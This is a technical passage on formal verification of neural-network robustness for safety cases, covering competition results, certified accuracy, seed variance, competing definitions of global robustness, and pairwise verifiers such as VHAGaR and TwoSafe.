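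The success rates do not carry over to ordinary inputs either. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet sets exclude images that plain linear relaxation could certify, which makes them harder than a random sample. Comparisons between years are also weak. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a main track with 16 benchmarks, compared with 24 a year later. Ladner and colleagues propose dedicated benchmarks for tracking progress.

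The wrong answers matter more than the unsettled problems when the results are used as safety evidence. The organisers penalised eight of the 13 tools for incorrect results or missing counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 penalties and α,β-CROWN had one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Even if a method is sound, the program that implements it can have bugs, in addition to the rounding errors that affect all such programs.

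The competition cannot catch every false proof. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, far more than any other entrant. The benchmark's designers had removed most problems with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. An assessor could trust such a result more if the tool also produced a proof that a separate program could check. Ladner and colleagues make this a long-term goal for the competition.

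### A bearing-life estimator

EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* (2023) summarises a joint study with Collins Aerospace of a deep-learning model that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Maintenance staff use the estimates on the ground. The partners applied formal methods and supporting statistical techniques to data quality, stability, robustness and intended behaviour. They concluded that formal methods can help to meet some of the objectives in EASA's concept paper, but that the tools need further development before they can handle networks with many inputs.

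Collins has also given the competition a benchmark of three networks for the same task. The networks take as input 400 to 800 sensor measurements from several successive moments. The robustness properties allow between 2 and 16 of these measurements to change by 5% to 40%. Other properties require the estimate to move in a consistent direction when readings shift, or to stay within a given range when the inputs stay within theirs. Seven tools settled all 62 problems, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples.

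Verifiers can therefore now handle networks of this size, and the counterexamples are useful to engineers. But the perturbation sets are narrow. Noise in a real sensor would disturb all of its readings at once, which a proof that lets 16 of 400 numbers vary does not cover. The robustness properties are also local. A script places them around points picked at random from a test set, so they only sample the ODD, while EASA requires stability over all of it under LM-12.

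### Certified accuracy

Researchers usually summarise many local proofs as certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier has proved locally robust at a stated radius. Some papers call it verified or certified robust accuracy. Randomized smoothing, a statistical method, also gives a certified accuracy, but each of its certificates has a small chance of being wrong.

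Maleki and Adibi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, distinguish this figure from true robust accuracy, the share of inputs that really are robust. The figure is a lower bound on that share because an incomplete verifier misses some robust inputs. Attacks supply an upper bound, because an input whose classification an attacker can change is not robust. In one of the paper's experiments, on a single network for handwritten digits, a verifier that needs little computation certified 14% of inputs and one that needs more certified 22%. Running the second verifier only on the inputs that the first could not certify brought the total to 36%, while the upper bound was 48%.

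Time limits have a similar effect. For the 2026 competition, Kaulen trained image classifiers to be easy to certify and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. On the CIFAR-10 image set, at a radius of two brightness steps out of 255, one network had a certified accuracy of 66.0% and a wider version had 60.3%. The verifier ran out of time on 6.6% of the images for the first network and 14.3% for the wider one. True robust accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 66.0% to 72.6% for the first and from 60.3% to 74.6% for the wider one, so the results don't show which network is more robust.

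The radius matters even more. For a radius of eight brightness steps, the best of Kaulen's CIFAR-10 networks reached a certified accuracy of only 35.5%. Its ordinary accuracy was 57.2%, against 83.5% for the comparable network trained for a radius of two steps. A certified accuracy is therefore meaningless without its radius and norm, and hard to interpret without the verifier and time limit.

### The effect of the training seed

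Training starts from random weights determined by a number called the seed. Le and Cao tested how much certified robustness depends on the seed. They trained ten small image classifiers on handwritten digits, identical except for the seed, and stopped training each at 99.4% accuracy. They trained ten more to detect frost in images of the surface of Mars, stopping at 84%. Within each group, they ran α,β-CROWN on every network using the same 100 test images, with a limit of five minutes per image.

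The digit networks were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At a radius of 0.007, the verifier certified 54.3% of the images on average, but the standard deviation between networks was 28.9 points. The gap between the best and the worst seed reached 83 points. The frost networks varied less, with a standard deviation of 4.9 to 11.8 points depending on the radius. For comparison, Le and Cao looked at 11 papers on improving certified robustness. The largest reported gain was 9.85 points, and none of the papers gave a confidence interval.

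The choice of images cannot explain the spread of nearly 30 points, because every network in a group was tested on the same images. The verifier could explain part of it, since a network may be robust at an image even if the proof takes longer than five minutes. Ten seeds and one small architecture are also limited evidence for a general claim, though the spread is large enough to take seriously.

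Each proof concerns only one set of weights, so the variation does not weaken it. But a retrained network could have far fewer certifiable inputs than the version it replaces, even with the same data, architecture and accuracy, so developers need to repeat the verification each time they retrain.

Developers could also train many networks and keep the one with the most certificates. Le and Cao object that this amounts to tuning on the test set, though that matters only if the developers then make claims about other inputs. To check whether a seed that does well on some images also does well on others, Le and Cao split the 100 images into halves and compared each network's results on the two. For the digits, the correlation was above 0.96. For the Mars images, it was much weaker at some radii (the paper gives the minimum as 0.31 in one place and 0.455 in another), so the best frost detector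 on one half could easily be unremarkable on the other.

### From certified test inputs to a robust network

Suppose a verifier certifies 95% of a test set. The network then assigns each of those inputs the same class throughout that input's perturbation set. If the test set is a random sample of the inputs the system will meet, and nobody used it to choose the network, we can reasonably expect that a verifier could certify about 95% of future inputs too. However, a high share of certified inputs does not show that the network is robust across its domain.

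A certificate covers only the immediate surroundings of one test input, and new inputs almost never fall there. The digit images have 784 pixels. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a certified box of radius 0.007 has sides 0.014 long and fills about 10⁻¹⁴⁵³ of the space of possible images. That fraction exaggerates the problem, because most of the space is meaningless noise. But two pictures of a handwritten 7 will nearly always differ by more than 0.007 in at least one pixel, so a certificate for one does not cover the other.

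An average over a test set can hide where a network is not robust. In the example network, a disturbance within a radius of 0.05 can change the class wherever the output is within 0.1 of the threshold. These inputs make up 13.5% of the unit square, so an exact verifier would certify about 86.5% of a test set spread evenly over the domain. For the same network, it would certify 100% of a test set in which both readings were always below 0.55. That score would give no information about the region where the alarm starts to sound, which is where small disturbances matter most.

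Some of these unsafe inputs are unavoidable, but an assessor would want to know where they lie and how often the system will encounter them. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 108,000 an hour, so if 1% are uncertifiable, the network handles 1,080 pictures an hour without a guarantee. It may classify all of them correctly, but successive pictures in a landing or a turn resemble one another, so the uncertified ones could come consecutively.

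Local methods can sometimes cover a whole domain. One set of problems in the 2026 competition requires safety properties of a control system to hold at every point of its state space. The systems have two to six state variables, and three tools settled all 12 problems. But these properties concern a single run of the network, while global robustness compares two runs.

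## Global robustness: why the obvious definition fails and what replaces it

The obvious way to extend local robustness to a whole domain D is to let both inputs vary. A classifier f would then be globally robust at radius ε if

class(f(x)) = class(f(x′)) for all x and x′ in D with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε.

*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) starts from this definition and notes that only a network that gives every input the same label can satisfy it, which a short proof confirms.

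### Why no useful classifier satisfies it

Suppose the domain is connected, meaning it is all in one piece, and the classifier puts inputs a and b in different classes. We can get from a to b through a chain of inputs, each within ε of the next. In a box of sensor ranges, the chain can follow the straight line from a to b. The definition requires each input in the chain to have the same class as the next, so a and b must have the same class, which contradicts the assumption.

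In the alarm network, with ε = 0.05 in the L∞ norm, a chain can start at (0.5, 0.5), where there is no alarm. Each step raises x1 by 0.05 and lowers x2 by 0.05, so after six steps the readings are (0.8, 0.2) and the alarm is on. The output rises by 0.1 at each step, from 1.0 to 1.6. The class changes on the fourth step, between (0.65, 0.35), where the output is exactly 1.3, and (0.7, 0.3), where it is 1.4.

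The proof does not depend on the network's architecture or training, so even a perfect classifier would fail to meet the definition. A smaller ε only makes the chain longer. The proof also applies to digital inputs, since images with 256 brightness levels still form a chain if ε is at least one level.

The proof does not apply to a domain made of separate pieces. Athavale and colleagues discuss two earlier fairness verifiers that divide inputs by categorical features and compare only inputs in the same category. The class may then differ between categories, but within a category it may not change with any continuous reading. A classifier that works from sensor readings could not meet that requirement.

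### Bounding the change in a number

For a network that outputs a quantity, the revised definition lets the output change by up to δ, as in the earlier formula for stability over the ODD. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this condition (ε, δ)-global robustness. Its motivating case is adaptive cruise control, where similar conditions should not lead to drastically different control actions.

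The chain no longer produces a contradiction, because each step may change the output by up to δ and the changes add up. The example network satisfies the condition for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, and each of the six steps above changes the output by the full 0.1.

This definition is weak because someone has to choose δ. With δ = 2, the example network passes for every ε, because its output always stays between 0 and 2. A meaningful δ has to come from the system, for instance how abruptly a car can safely change its braking.

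For a classifier, the bound does not determine whether the class changes. For example, the step from 1.3 to 1.4 stays within δ = 0.1 but switches the alarm on. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao et al., 2024) makes the same objection to guarantees that only limit how fast the scores change.

The same bound does protect the class away from the boundary. An output more than 0.1 above the threshold cannot fall to it within ε = 0.05. If a network compares several scores, the highest score may fall by δ while another rises by δ, so the margin has to exceed 2δ. The definitions for classifiers therefore guarantee the class well away from the boundary and make an exception near it.

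### Letting the classifier abstain

*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) adds a label, ⊥, for inputs that the classifier cannot certify. The classifier is ε-globally robust if it gives any two inputs within ε of each other the same class, or gives ⊥ to at least one of them. A chain of inputs, each within ε of the next, can now lead from class A to class B only through inputs labelled ⊥. Regions with different classes are therefore more than ε apart, and the inputs between them are labelled ⊥.

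Engineers can make any classifier meet this definition by wrapping it in a check that returns a class only when it can certify local robustness at radius ε/2, and otherwise returns ⊥. Suppose two inputs within ε of each other received different classes. Their midpoint lies within ε/2 of both, so the underlying network would have to assign it both classes, which is impossible. Leino and colleagues build the check into the network with Lipschitz bounds, which a later section explains.

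For the example network and a global radius of 0.1, the check certifies "alarm" when the output is above 1.4 and "no alarm" when it is at most 1.2. The network abstains on inputs whose output falls in between. These inputs make up the 13.5% of the unit square where, as calculated earlier, a disturbance of 0.05 can change the class.

The drawback is that these inputs get no answer. The definition also allows a tiny disturbance to change "alarm" to ⊥, and this must happen somewhere in the domain.

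The factor of two is easy to overlook when reading a claimed radius. At (0.71, 0.2) the output is 1.42 and the wrapped network raises the alarm. If x1 falls by 0.08, the output drops to 1.26, the underlying network changes its class, and the wrapped network returns ⊥. A global radius of 0.1 guarantees that disturbances of up to 0.1 never turn the alarm into an explicit "no alarm", but it guarantees an unchanged underlying class only for disturbances of up to 0.05.

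### Using confidence as the exception

A network's scores can also show which inputs are near the boundary. Many classifiers apply the softmax function, which replaces each score s with e^s and divides it by the sum of these exponentials over all classes. The results are positive and add up to 1, and the largest is called the network's confidence. This confidence may differ from the probability that the answer is right.

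In 2024, Athavale and colleagues restricted the naive definition to pairs in which at least one input has a confidence above a threshold τ:

class(f(x)) = class(f(x′)) for all x and x′ in D with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and conf(x) > τ.

This condition is asymmetric because it places no requirement on the confidence at x′. Every confidently classified input must lie more than ε from any input of another class. The condition provides no guarantee for pairs in which both inputs have low confidence.

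In their 2026 paper, Athavale and colleagues argue that the asymmetric condition is often too strict. Suppose a network identifies a dog with 95% confidence, and changing a few pixels makes it answer "cat" with 60% confidence. The asymmetric condition counts this as a violation for any τ below 0.95. But if the system rejects every answer below 80% confidence, it will never act on the "cat" answer. They therefore propose a symmetric condition, which adds the requirement conf(x′) > τ so that it compares only pairs where the confidence is above the threshold for both inputs. The symmetric condition does not protect a confident answer from changing to a different, low-confidence one.

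They separate the two conditions with a classifier that has one real input x. Its score for class 0 is x, and its score for class 1 is always 0. It therefore chooses class 0 when x is at least 0, with confidence given by the logistic function 1/(1 + e^−x). This confidence reaches 0.75 at x = ln 3, about 1.10, and by symmetry the confidence for class 1 reaches 0.75 at x = −ln 3.

When τ = 0.75 and ε = 1.5, the symmetric condition holds because confident inputs of different classes lie at least 2·ln 3 (about 2.20) apart, which is more than ε. The asymmetric condition fails for the inputs 1.1 and −0.4, which are exactly 1.5 apart, because 1.1 is in class 0 with a confidence just above 0.75 and −0.4 is in class 1 with a confidence of about 0.60. At this ε, the asymmetric condition needs a threshold of about 0.82, while the symmetric one needs only about 0.68.

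An asymmetric guarantee always implies a symmetric one at the same radius and threshold. In a box-shaped domain, an asymmetric guarantee at radius ε also implies a symmetric one at 2ε. If two confident inputs of different classes lay within 2ε of each other, their midpoint would lie within ε of both and would have to be assigned both classes. In the logistic example, the largest radius at τ = 0.75 is ln 3 for the asymmetric guarantee and 2·ln 3 for the symmetric one.

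If a system abstains, outputting ⊥, whenever the original network's confidence is τ or less, then the system meets Leino and colleagues' definition exactly when the original network meets the symmetric condition. However, Leino and colleagues use a certified distance to the boundary to decide when to abstain, whereas a confidence threshold uses the network's own scores, which may be high even close to the boundary.

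### Finding the smallest sufficient margin

A fixed threshold raises the question of who sets it and why. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, look instead for the lowest level of confidence at which a network is robust. They measure confidence by the margin, the gap between the score of the chosen class and the next-highest score, without softmax. A network is robust for a class at level m if no allowed perturbation changes the classification of any input that it puts in that class with a margin of at least m. The smallest such m is the minimal globally robust bound. (They write δ for this level, which is unrelated to the output tolerance above.)

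For class 0 in the logistic example, the margin is x, so the bound for ε = 1.5 is 1.5. The condition is asymmetric because it places no requirement on the margin after the perturbation. It also covers changes that a small norm does not capture, such as rotating, shifting or brightening an image, or blacking out part of it.

A targeted version of global robustness rules out only particular mistakes. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen studied the effect on a digit classifier of placing a black square five pixels wide near the centre of the image. If the network classifies an image as a 5 with a margin above 2, the square can never change the classification to a 4, but ruling out a change to a 0 requires a margin above 13. Engineers preparing a safety case can therefore put the most effort into the most dangerous mistakes.

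The guarantee covers only inputs whose margins exceed the bound. For a small digit classifier and L∞ perturbations of up to 0.1, the bound averaged about 81% of the largest margin the network can produce for any input. The most confident image in the dataset reached only 73% of that maximum, so for a typical pair of classes the guarantee covers none of the dataset. With perturbations of up to 0.05, the bound fell to 58%. For another network and shifts of one to three pixels, the bound was 93%, while the most confident image reached 30%.

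Such high bounds do not prove that the network is fragile on ordinary digits, because the definition covers every possible image, including meaningless noise. One confidently classified noise image that changes class can raise the bound. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen would accept restricting the definition to meaningful images in principle, but they note that those images generally have no formal description.

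### Restricting the domain to meaningful inputs

Several researchers have tried to supply one. Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, use generative models, which are networks that turn random numbers into realistic images. They train one for each class, so that one model produces only 3s and another only 8s. A classifier is robust in their sense if, for each class, a random draw z satisfies the following with probability at least 1 − δ: the classifier gives the correct label to the image generated from every z′ within ε of z. (Here δ is a probability.)

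This avoids the chain argument because every image from one model is supposed to belong to the same class. But the definition now depends on the generator. Five people looked at 100 generated digits, and four of the images were either "rubbish" or wrongly identified. The definition also measures distance between random draws rather than between images. Fijalkow and Gupta observed that nearby draws usually give similar images, but they do not bound the difference, so an engineer can't convert their ε into an amount of sensor noise.

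They argue that the choice of generator matters little, because two generators trained on separate halves of a dataset gave similar results. Their other experiments suggest that the choice can matter when the training data differ more. One classifier correctly labeled 98.9% of unperturbed images from a generator trained on standard digits, but 92.8% when the generator's training data also included rotated, sheared and shifted digits.

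Li and colleagues describe the inputs with a probabilistic program, which generates examples of a class through a series of random choices. Experts can design the program's structure. The robustness risk is the probability that a randomly generated input has another input within radius r that breaks the chosen condition, such as keeping the same class. Li and colleagues relax this definition by tolerating violations that fill at most a share t of an input's neighbourhood and by accepting a small additional risk overall.

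The estimated share of generated inputs that are robust depends heavily on the tolerance t. For a classifier of handwritten characters, it was about 95% at t = 10⁻⁵ but only about 74% at t = 10⁻¹⁵. An attacker could search for the remaining violations, so this relaxation suits random noise better than deliberate attacks. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, explicitly target non-adversarial settings. They require only that a randomly drawn pair of nearby inputs have a small probability of violating robustness.

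Li and colleagues also assume that an ideal program generates inputs well away from the true boundaries between classes. This is plausible for handwriting, where a character halfway between two letters is rare and arguably meaningless, but much less plausible for a collision warning, because cars pass through every distance between safe and unsafe. Inputs on the true boundary are therefore ordinary, and excluding them would remove the cases the warning is meant to handle.

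Other researchers specify regions of the input space instead of generating examples. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025), a study of anomaly detection for spacecraft, uses "global robustness" to mean a list of constraints on the input. If an input satisfies them, the network is guaranteed to assign it a particular class. This property concerns single runs of the network, and engineers can check the constraints on each new input. The published constraints cover only one type of anomaly, and there is no guarantee for inputs that don't satisfy them.

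In *Global Robustness Verification Networks*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) define a globally robust network as one with no adversarial examples anywhere in its input space. To make this checkable, they look for small isolated regions of a class and narrow regions that protrude into another class. This test accepts ordinary boundaries, but it also accepts a smooth boundary in the wrong place. It can also flag a small region that is correct because it represents a rare condition the network has to recognise.

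### Abstention, overconfidence and rescaled scores

A network that always outputs ⊥ satisfies Leino and colleagues' definition. Likewise, a network whose confidence never exceeds τ satisfies global robustness under either confidence condition. Both guarantees are vacuous because they cover no inputs. Leino and colleagues guard against this by also reporting certified accuracy. A global certificate needs a similar figure alongside it, preferably measured on inputs typical of the ODD.

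Vacuous guarantees are a practical concern. In 2024, Athavale and colleagues tested a network that sorts loan applicants into good and bad credit risks. They found counterexamples for confidence thresholds below 0.7 but proved the asymmetric condition above 0.75, and they concluded that the network is robust there "for all input distances". Taken literally, that claim would make the guarantee vacuous. If ε were larger than the whole domain, every input would have to share the class of any input above the threshold. The counterexamples show that the network assigns inputs to both classes, so no input could be above the threshold. The experiments went only up to ε = 1.0, so the result may still cover some applicants, but showing this would require an example of an input above the threshold.

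Athavale and colleagues acknowledge the risk but reply that an accurate network with low confidence is miscalibrated and undesirable anyway. This reply does not help much with the credit network, which was right 71% of the time. A well-calibrated version would have an average confidence of about 0.71, which is below the threshold. In their 2026 experiments, they searched for inputs with confidence above each threshold and found them for every benchmark except ACAS Xu, so their proofs for that collision-avoidance network may be vacuous.

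The opposite case is a network that is confident almost everywhere. If its confidence exceeded τ at every input, both confidence conditions would reduce to the naive definition, and the network would fail. In practice the scores usually vary continuously, so the top two are equal at the boundary and confidence dips there, but the dip may be far narrower than ε. If the logistic classifier's scores were 1,000 times larger, its confidence would exceed 0.75 everywhere except within about 0.001 of the boundary, and it would fail both conditions even at ε = 0.01. This failure is informative because the network gives confident, contradictory answers to nearly identical inputs. None of these definitions detects a network that is confidently wrong across a wide region, a limitation that matters most for the strange inputs discussed in the section on corner cases.

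Yet multiplying the scores by 1,000 changes only the classifier's confidence, not its decisions, because the highest score stays the highest under any positive factor. The table shows the logistic classifier with τ = 0.75 and ε = 1.5.

| Scores multiplied by | Confidence exceeds 0.75 when x is | Asymmetric condition | Symmetric condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | above 2.20 or below −2.20 | Holds | Holds |
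| 1 | above 1.10 or below −1.10 | Fails | Holds |
| 2 | above 0.55 or below −0.55 | Fails | Fails |

All three versions put every input in the same class, so a developer could pass either condition by shrinking the scores. The guarantee would then cover fewer inputs, but a reader told only that the network "is globally robust at τ = 0.75" would not know this. Temperature scaling, a common and legitimate calibration method, also rescales the scores by dividing them all by a constant. Engineers who recalibrate a network after verifying it therefore need to verify it again or adjust the threshold.

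Rescaling the scores affects two of the other definitions less. The minimal bound scales with the scores, so it still selects the same inputs, and Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's percentages of the largest possible margin do not change. Leino and colleagues' check depends on distances between inputs, so the network abstains on the same inputs. The problem hardly arises for a regression network because its output is a physical quantity with fixed units.

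### Systems with and without a fallback

If a system can hand over to a pilot or a simpler controller whenever confidence is τ or lower, the symmetric condition rules out the worst outcome, in which a disturbance changes one accepted answer into another. Athavale and colleagues have this use in mind when they suggest sending low-confidence cases for manual inspection.

However, the system receives only the disturbed reading. If the logistic pair is reversed, the undisturbed reading is −0.4, which the network puts in class 1 with 60% confidence, so the system would have handed over. A sensor error changes the reading to 1.1, and the system instead accepts class 0 with 75% confidence. The symmetric condition allows this, but the asymmetric condition rules it out because it guarantees that an accepted answer is also the network's answer for the undisturbed input.

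The symmetric condition, or the equivalent definition with ⊥, therefore suits a system with a fallback if the system can tolerate acting on an input that should have gone to the fallback. Otherwise, it needs the asymmetric condition or a local robustness check on each input it receives. The minimal bound can also serve as the threshold, and the guarantee works in both directions if the perturbation can be reversed, as with noise within an L∞ radius. Blacking out part of an image is irreversible, so a large margin on the obstructed image does not guarantee the class of the clear one.

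In either case, the system has to use the same threshold in operation as in the proof, and the fallback has to handle the workload. The example network would hand over 13.5% of evenly spread inputs to the fallback, and a reading hovering near the boundary could trigger repeated handovers.

The symmetric condition is a poor fit for a system without a fallback, because it leaves out low-confidence answers that the system still has to act on. The asymmetric condition is better because an undisturbed input above the threshold keeps its class under the disturbance, even if the network's confidence drops. Inputs near the boundary remain unprotected, and the chain argument shows that no classifier can protect them all. Engineers must either show that either class would be safe there or have the network output a quantity and bound its change. A controller that chooses between full braking and none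 must switch abruptly somewhere, but one that adjusts the brakes gradually can satisfy an (ε, δ) condition over its whole domain.

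## Proving global robustness by comparing pairs of inputs

A counterexample to global robustness is always a pair of inputs, so no single run of a network can violate it. The alarm network outputs 1.4 at (0.7, 0.3), but this can reveal a violation only when compared with the output at a nearby input, such as (0.65, 0.35). Computer scientists call global robustness a 2-safety property, which is one kind of hyperproperty, meaning a property that relates several runs of the same program.

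Local robustness also compares two outputs, but the engineer fixes one input in advance, so its output is known. Only the other run of the network is unknown, and most verifiers can only check properties of one unknown run.

### Two copies of one network

Self-composition turns a question about two runs of a network into a question about one run of a larger network. The technique comes from computer security, where researchers use it to prove that a program does not leak secret data. An engineer combines two copies of the network, which have the same weights but separate inputs, and adds constraints that keep the two inputs close together.

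For the example network with ε = 0.1 in the L∞ norm, the combined network has four ReLUs and four inputs, x1, x2, x1′ and x2′. The constraints |x1 − x1′| ≤ 0.1 and |x2 − x2′| ≤ 0.1 link the two copies. An existing solver can now check whether the two outputs can differ by more than 0.2, because this depends on only one run of the combined network. The outputs cannot differ by more than that, by the same calculation that gave a limit of 0.1 for ε = 0.05.

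The proof fails if a verifier drops the link and bounds each copy separately over the whole square. The zonotope shown earlier puts each output between 0 and 3, so the bounds allow a difference of up to 3. Even the exact range of 0 to 2 would allow a difference of 2, ten times the true maximum.

Linking only the inputs of the two copies helps, but a verifier that relaxes each ReLU still proves a loose bound. For the nearby inputs (0.5, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.6), the second ReLU receives zero in both copies, so it outputs zero in both. But over the whole square, linear relaxation allows this ReLU to output anything from 0 to 0.5 when its input is zero, so the verifier must allow 0 in one copy and 0.5 in the other. The first ReLU adds a real difference of 0.2, so the verifier can only prove a bound of 0.7.

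Exact solvers avoid this looseness, but the second copy makes them much slower. With 20 unstable ReLUs, an exact search may have to check about a million on/off combinations. Two copies have 40, which gives about a trillion combinations. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen describe this as doubling the exponent. Larger regions also make more ReLUs unstable. When Fukuda and colleagues perturbed all of a network's inputs instead of one in eight, the average number of unstable ReLUs rose from 17 to 406, out of 2,068.

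In *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022) measured how fast solving time grows with network size when computing the largest possible output change for small networks that predict cars' fuel consumption. A mixed-integer solver took 0.8 seconds for 16 neurons and 74 seconds for 32. Reluplex took eight hours for 16 neurons and did not finish within a day for 32. With 64 neurons, neither finished within 24 hours. (A table note in the paper swaps the two solvers; these figures follow the main text.)

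### Carrying the difference through the network

Wang and colleagues overcome this limit by computing an upper bound instead of the exact answer. For each hidden neuron, they add a variable for the difference between its values in the two copies. This helps because a ReLU never enlarges a difference. If its input rises by d, its output rises by between 0 and d.

In the example network, the second ReLU's inputs differ by at most 0.2 between the copies. If they differ by Δ, the relaxation used by Wang and colleagues keeps the difference between the ReLU's outputs within 0.1 of Δ/2. For (0.5, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.6), Δ is zero, so the relaxation allows the outputs to differ by at most 0.1 instead of 0.5. The bound for the whole network falls from 0.7 to 0.3, and the true maximum is 0.2.

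To handle larger networks, the method cuts the network into overlapping blocks of two or three layers and solves a separate problem for each. Each block passes on two ranges for every neuron, one for its value and one for the difference between its values in the two copies of the network. The method also keeps the exact on-or-off encoding for the neurons with the loosest relaxation, 30 per layer in the image networks.

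For the four fuel-consumption networks small enough to solve exactly, the bound was 13% to 40% above the true maximum. Computing the bound took 50 seconds for the network with 64 neurons. It took 3.5 hours for the largest network, a classifier of handwritten digits with 784 inputs and 5,824 neurons, with noise of up to two brightness steps out of 255.

The exact maximum output change for that network is unknown, so Wang and colleagues attacked every image in the dataset to look for large changes. The attack changed one of the scores by 0.519, while the proved bound was 1.521, about three times as large. The true maximum lies between these figures. The gap may come from a loose bound, a weak attack, or worst-case inputs that look nothing like the dataset's images. For a smaller network with 1,416 neurons, the bound was less than twice what the attack found, so the results became less precise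 as the networks grew.

These bounds limit how much each score can change, so they guarantee that the predicted class stays the same only where its margin is large enough. For the largest network, Wang and colleagues report bounds for two digits' scores, and the bounds add up to about 2.7. If one of those digits scores higher than the other by more than this sum, the noise cannot reverse their order.

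### Putting confidence into the proof

In 2024, Athavale and colleagues built the first verifier for the asymmetric confidence condition. They encoded two copies of the network in Marabou, a complete solver that accepts ReLUs, maxima and linear constraints. Marabou cannot handle the exponentials in softmax, so they replaced softmax with an approximation.

The confidence in a class is a logistic function of the gap between its score and a smooth maximum of the other scores. With n classes, the smooth maximum exceeds the ordinary maximum by at most ln(n − 1), so the method uses the ordinary maximum and corrects for the difference. It then replaces the logistic curve with 35 straight segments that stay within 0.005 of it.

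Apart from a small term for the segments, the error in the confidence is at most

(n − 2) / (√(n − 1) + 1)².

The error is 0 for two classes, about 0.17 for three and 0.33 for five. To certify a three-class network at a confidence of 0.9, the tool has to prove the property at a confidence of about 0.73, a stronger claim that may be false. With ten classes the error would reach 0.5. Athavale and colleagues limit the method to networks with two to five outputs.

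One of their fairness tests checked whether changing only a person's recorded ethnicity could change a three-class prediction of reoffending. The tool proved that it could not when the confidence was above 0.999, and found a real counterexample with a confidence of 0.969. The question remained open between those values.

That fairness proof took nearly three hours, while the robustness queries took about a minute or less. But the networks were tiny and used tabular data on credit, income, reoffending and law exams. Athavale and colleagues give their size as up to 50 neurons in their 2024 paper and up to 15 ReLUs in their 2026 paper.

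### Searching for the most confident failure

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's tool, VHAGaR, computes the minimal globally robust bound, the smallest margin above which every input is safe from a given perturbation. A mixed-integer solver cannot directly handle a requirement on every input, so VHAGaR searches for the largest margin at which the perturbation can still change an input's class. This gives the bound because any input with a larger margin is safe.

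The solver computes a lower and an upper limit on this margin. Each failure it finds raises the lower limit, and each set of possibilities it rules out reduces the upper limit. Engineers can stop the search at any time and still have a valid guarantee for margins above the upper limit.

VHAGaR speeds up the search by computing how neuron values in the two copies of the network must be related. Suppose the perturbation blacks out one pixel. A first-layer neuron that is not connected to this pixel has the same value in both copies, so the solver needs one on-or-off variable for it instead of two. If a neuron has a positive weight on the pixel, its value in the perturbed copy can only be lower or the same. VHAGaR propagates these relations to later layers.

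VHAGaR also begins with an attack that has no fixed target image. The attack starts from up to 10,000 inputs with a wide range of margins, then adjusts the inputs and their perturbations together to find confidently classified inputs whose class changes when perturbed. The most confident one it finds gives the solver an early lower bound. In tests on two networks, the relations and the attack together made VHAGaR about 79 times faster.

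The results depend heavily on the perturbation. For a digit classifier with 550 neurons, the analysis took 1.2 minutes on average when the perturbation blacked out a square nine pixels wide near the centre, and the lower and upper limits met at 36% of the largest possible margin. For L∞ noise of up to 0.05, the limits were still at 23% and 44% after three hours. Noise can change every pixel, so no neuron is certain to have the same value in both copies.

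Network size did not reliably predict difficulty. On a digit classifier with 2,077 neurons, the limits for the same noise met at 25% in about five minutes. On a 550-neuron classifier of clothing images, they were still apart, at 30% and 59%, after almost three hours.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen also adapted Marabou to this problem. In their main results, the upper limit Marabou computed was always above the largest margin the network can produce, so it guaranteed nothing.

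Each of VHAGaR's reported times covers one original class and one target class, and a ten-class network has 90 such pairs. At five minutes per pair, checking all 90 in sequence would take 7.5 hours. The experiments ran on a server with eight graphics processors and two terabytes of memory, far more than the other teams used.

### Sharing the disturbance between the copies

In 2026, Athavale and colleagues replaced their Marabou-based method with TwoSafe, which uses zonotopes. A zonotope writes each quantity as a constant plus multiples of variables that range from −1 to 1. TwoSafe carries three zonotopes through the network, one for each of the two copies and one for the difference between them.

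To see why the third is useful, suppose both copies of the example network receive the same input, so their outputs must be equal. Each copy has its own error variable for the second ReLU, with coefficient 0.5. Subtracting one zonotope from the other doesn't cancel these errors, so the result allows a difference of up to 1. A zonotope that tracks the difference directly is zero at every layer.

VeryDiff, an earlier tool, used this approach to compare two different networks on the same input. Global robustness needs the reverse, one network on two different inputs, and encoding those inputs is harder than it looks. Take a single reading between 0 and 1, with ε = 0.1:

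- If both copies use 0.5 + 0.5·e1, their inputs are always equal. The tool would check only identical pairs, and its proofs would be unsound.
- If each copy has its own variable, their inputs can differ by up to 1 and the link is lost.
- If the second input is the first plus 0.1·e2, it can reach −0.1 or 1.1. This is sound, but it can produce false counterexamples outside the domain.

Athavale and colleagues give each copy half of the disturbance:

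x = 0.5 + 0.45·e1 + 0.05·e2 and x′ = 0.5 + 0.45·e1 + 0.05·e3.

The shared variable e1 sets a common position, and each input can move up to 0.05 away from it. Both inputs range exactly from 0 to 1, and they differ by at most 0.1. Athavale and colleagues call this form a differential halo zonotope. They used the proof assistant Isabelle to check that the zonotope covers every permitted pair and no others.

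At the output, TwoSafe checks, for each pair of different classes, whether one copy could predict the first class while the other predicts the second. The symmetric condition requires both predictions to have confidence above τ, so the highest score in each copy must exceed every other score by at least ln(τ/(1 − τ)), which is about 2.2 for τ = 0.9. These constraints are linear, and if no point satisfies them for any pair of classes, the network is robust.

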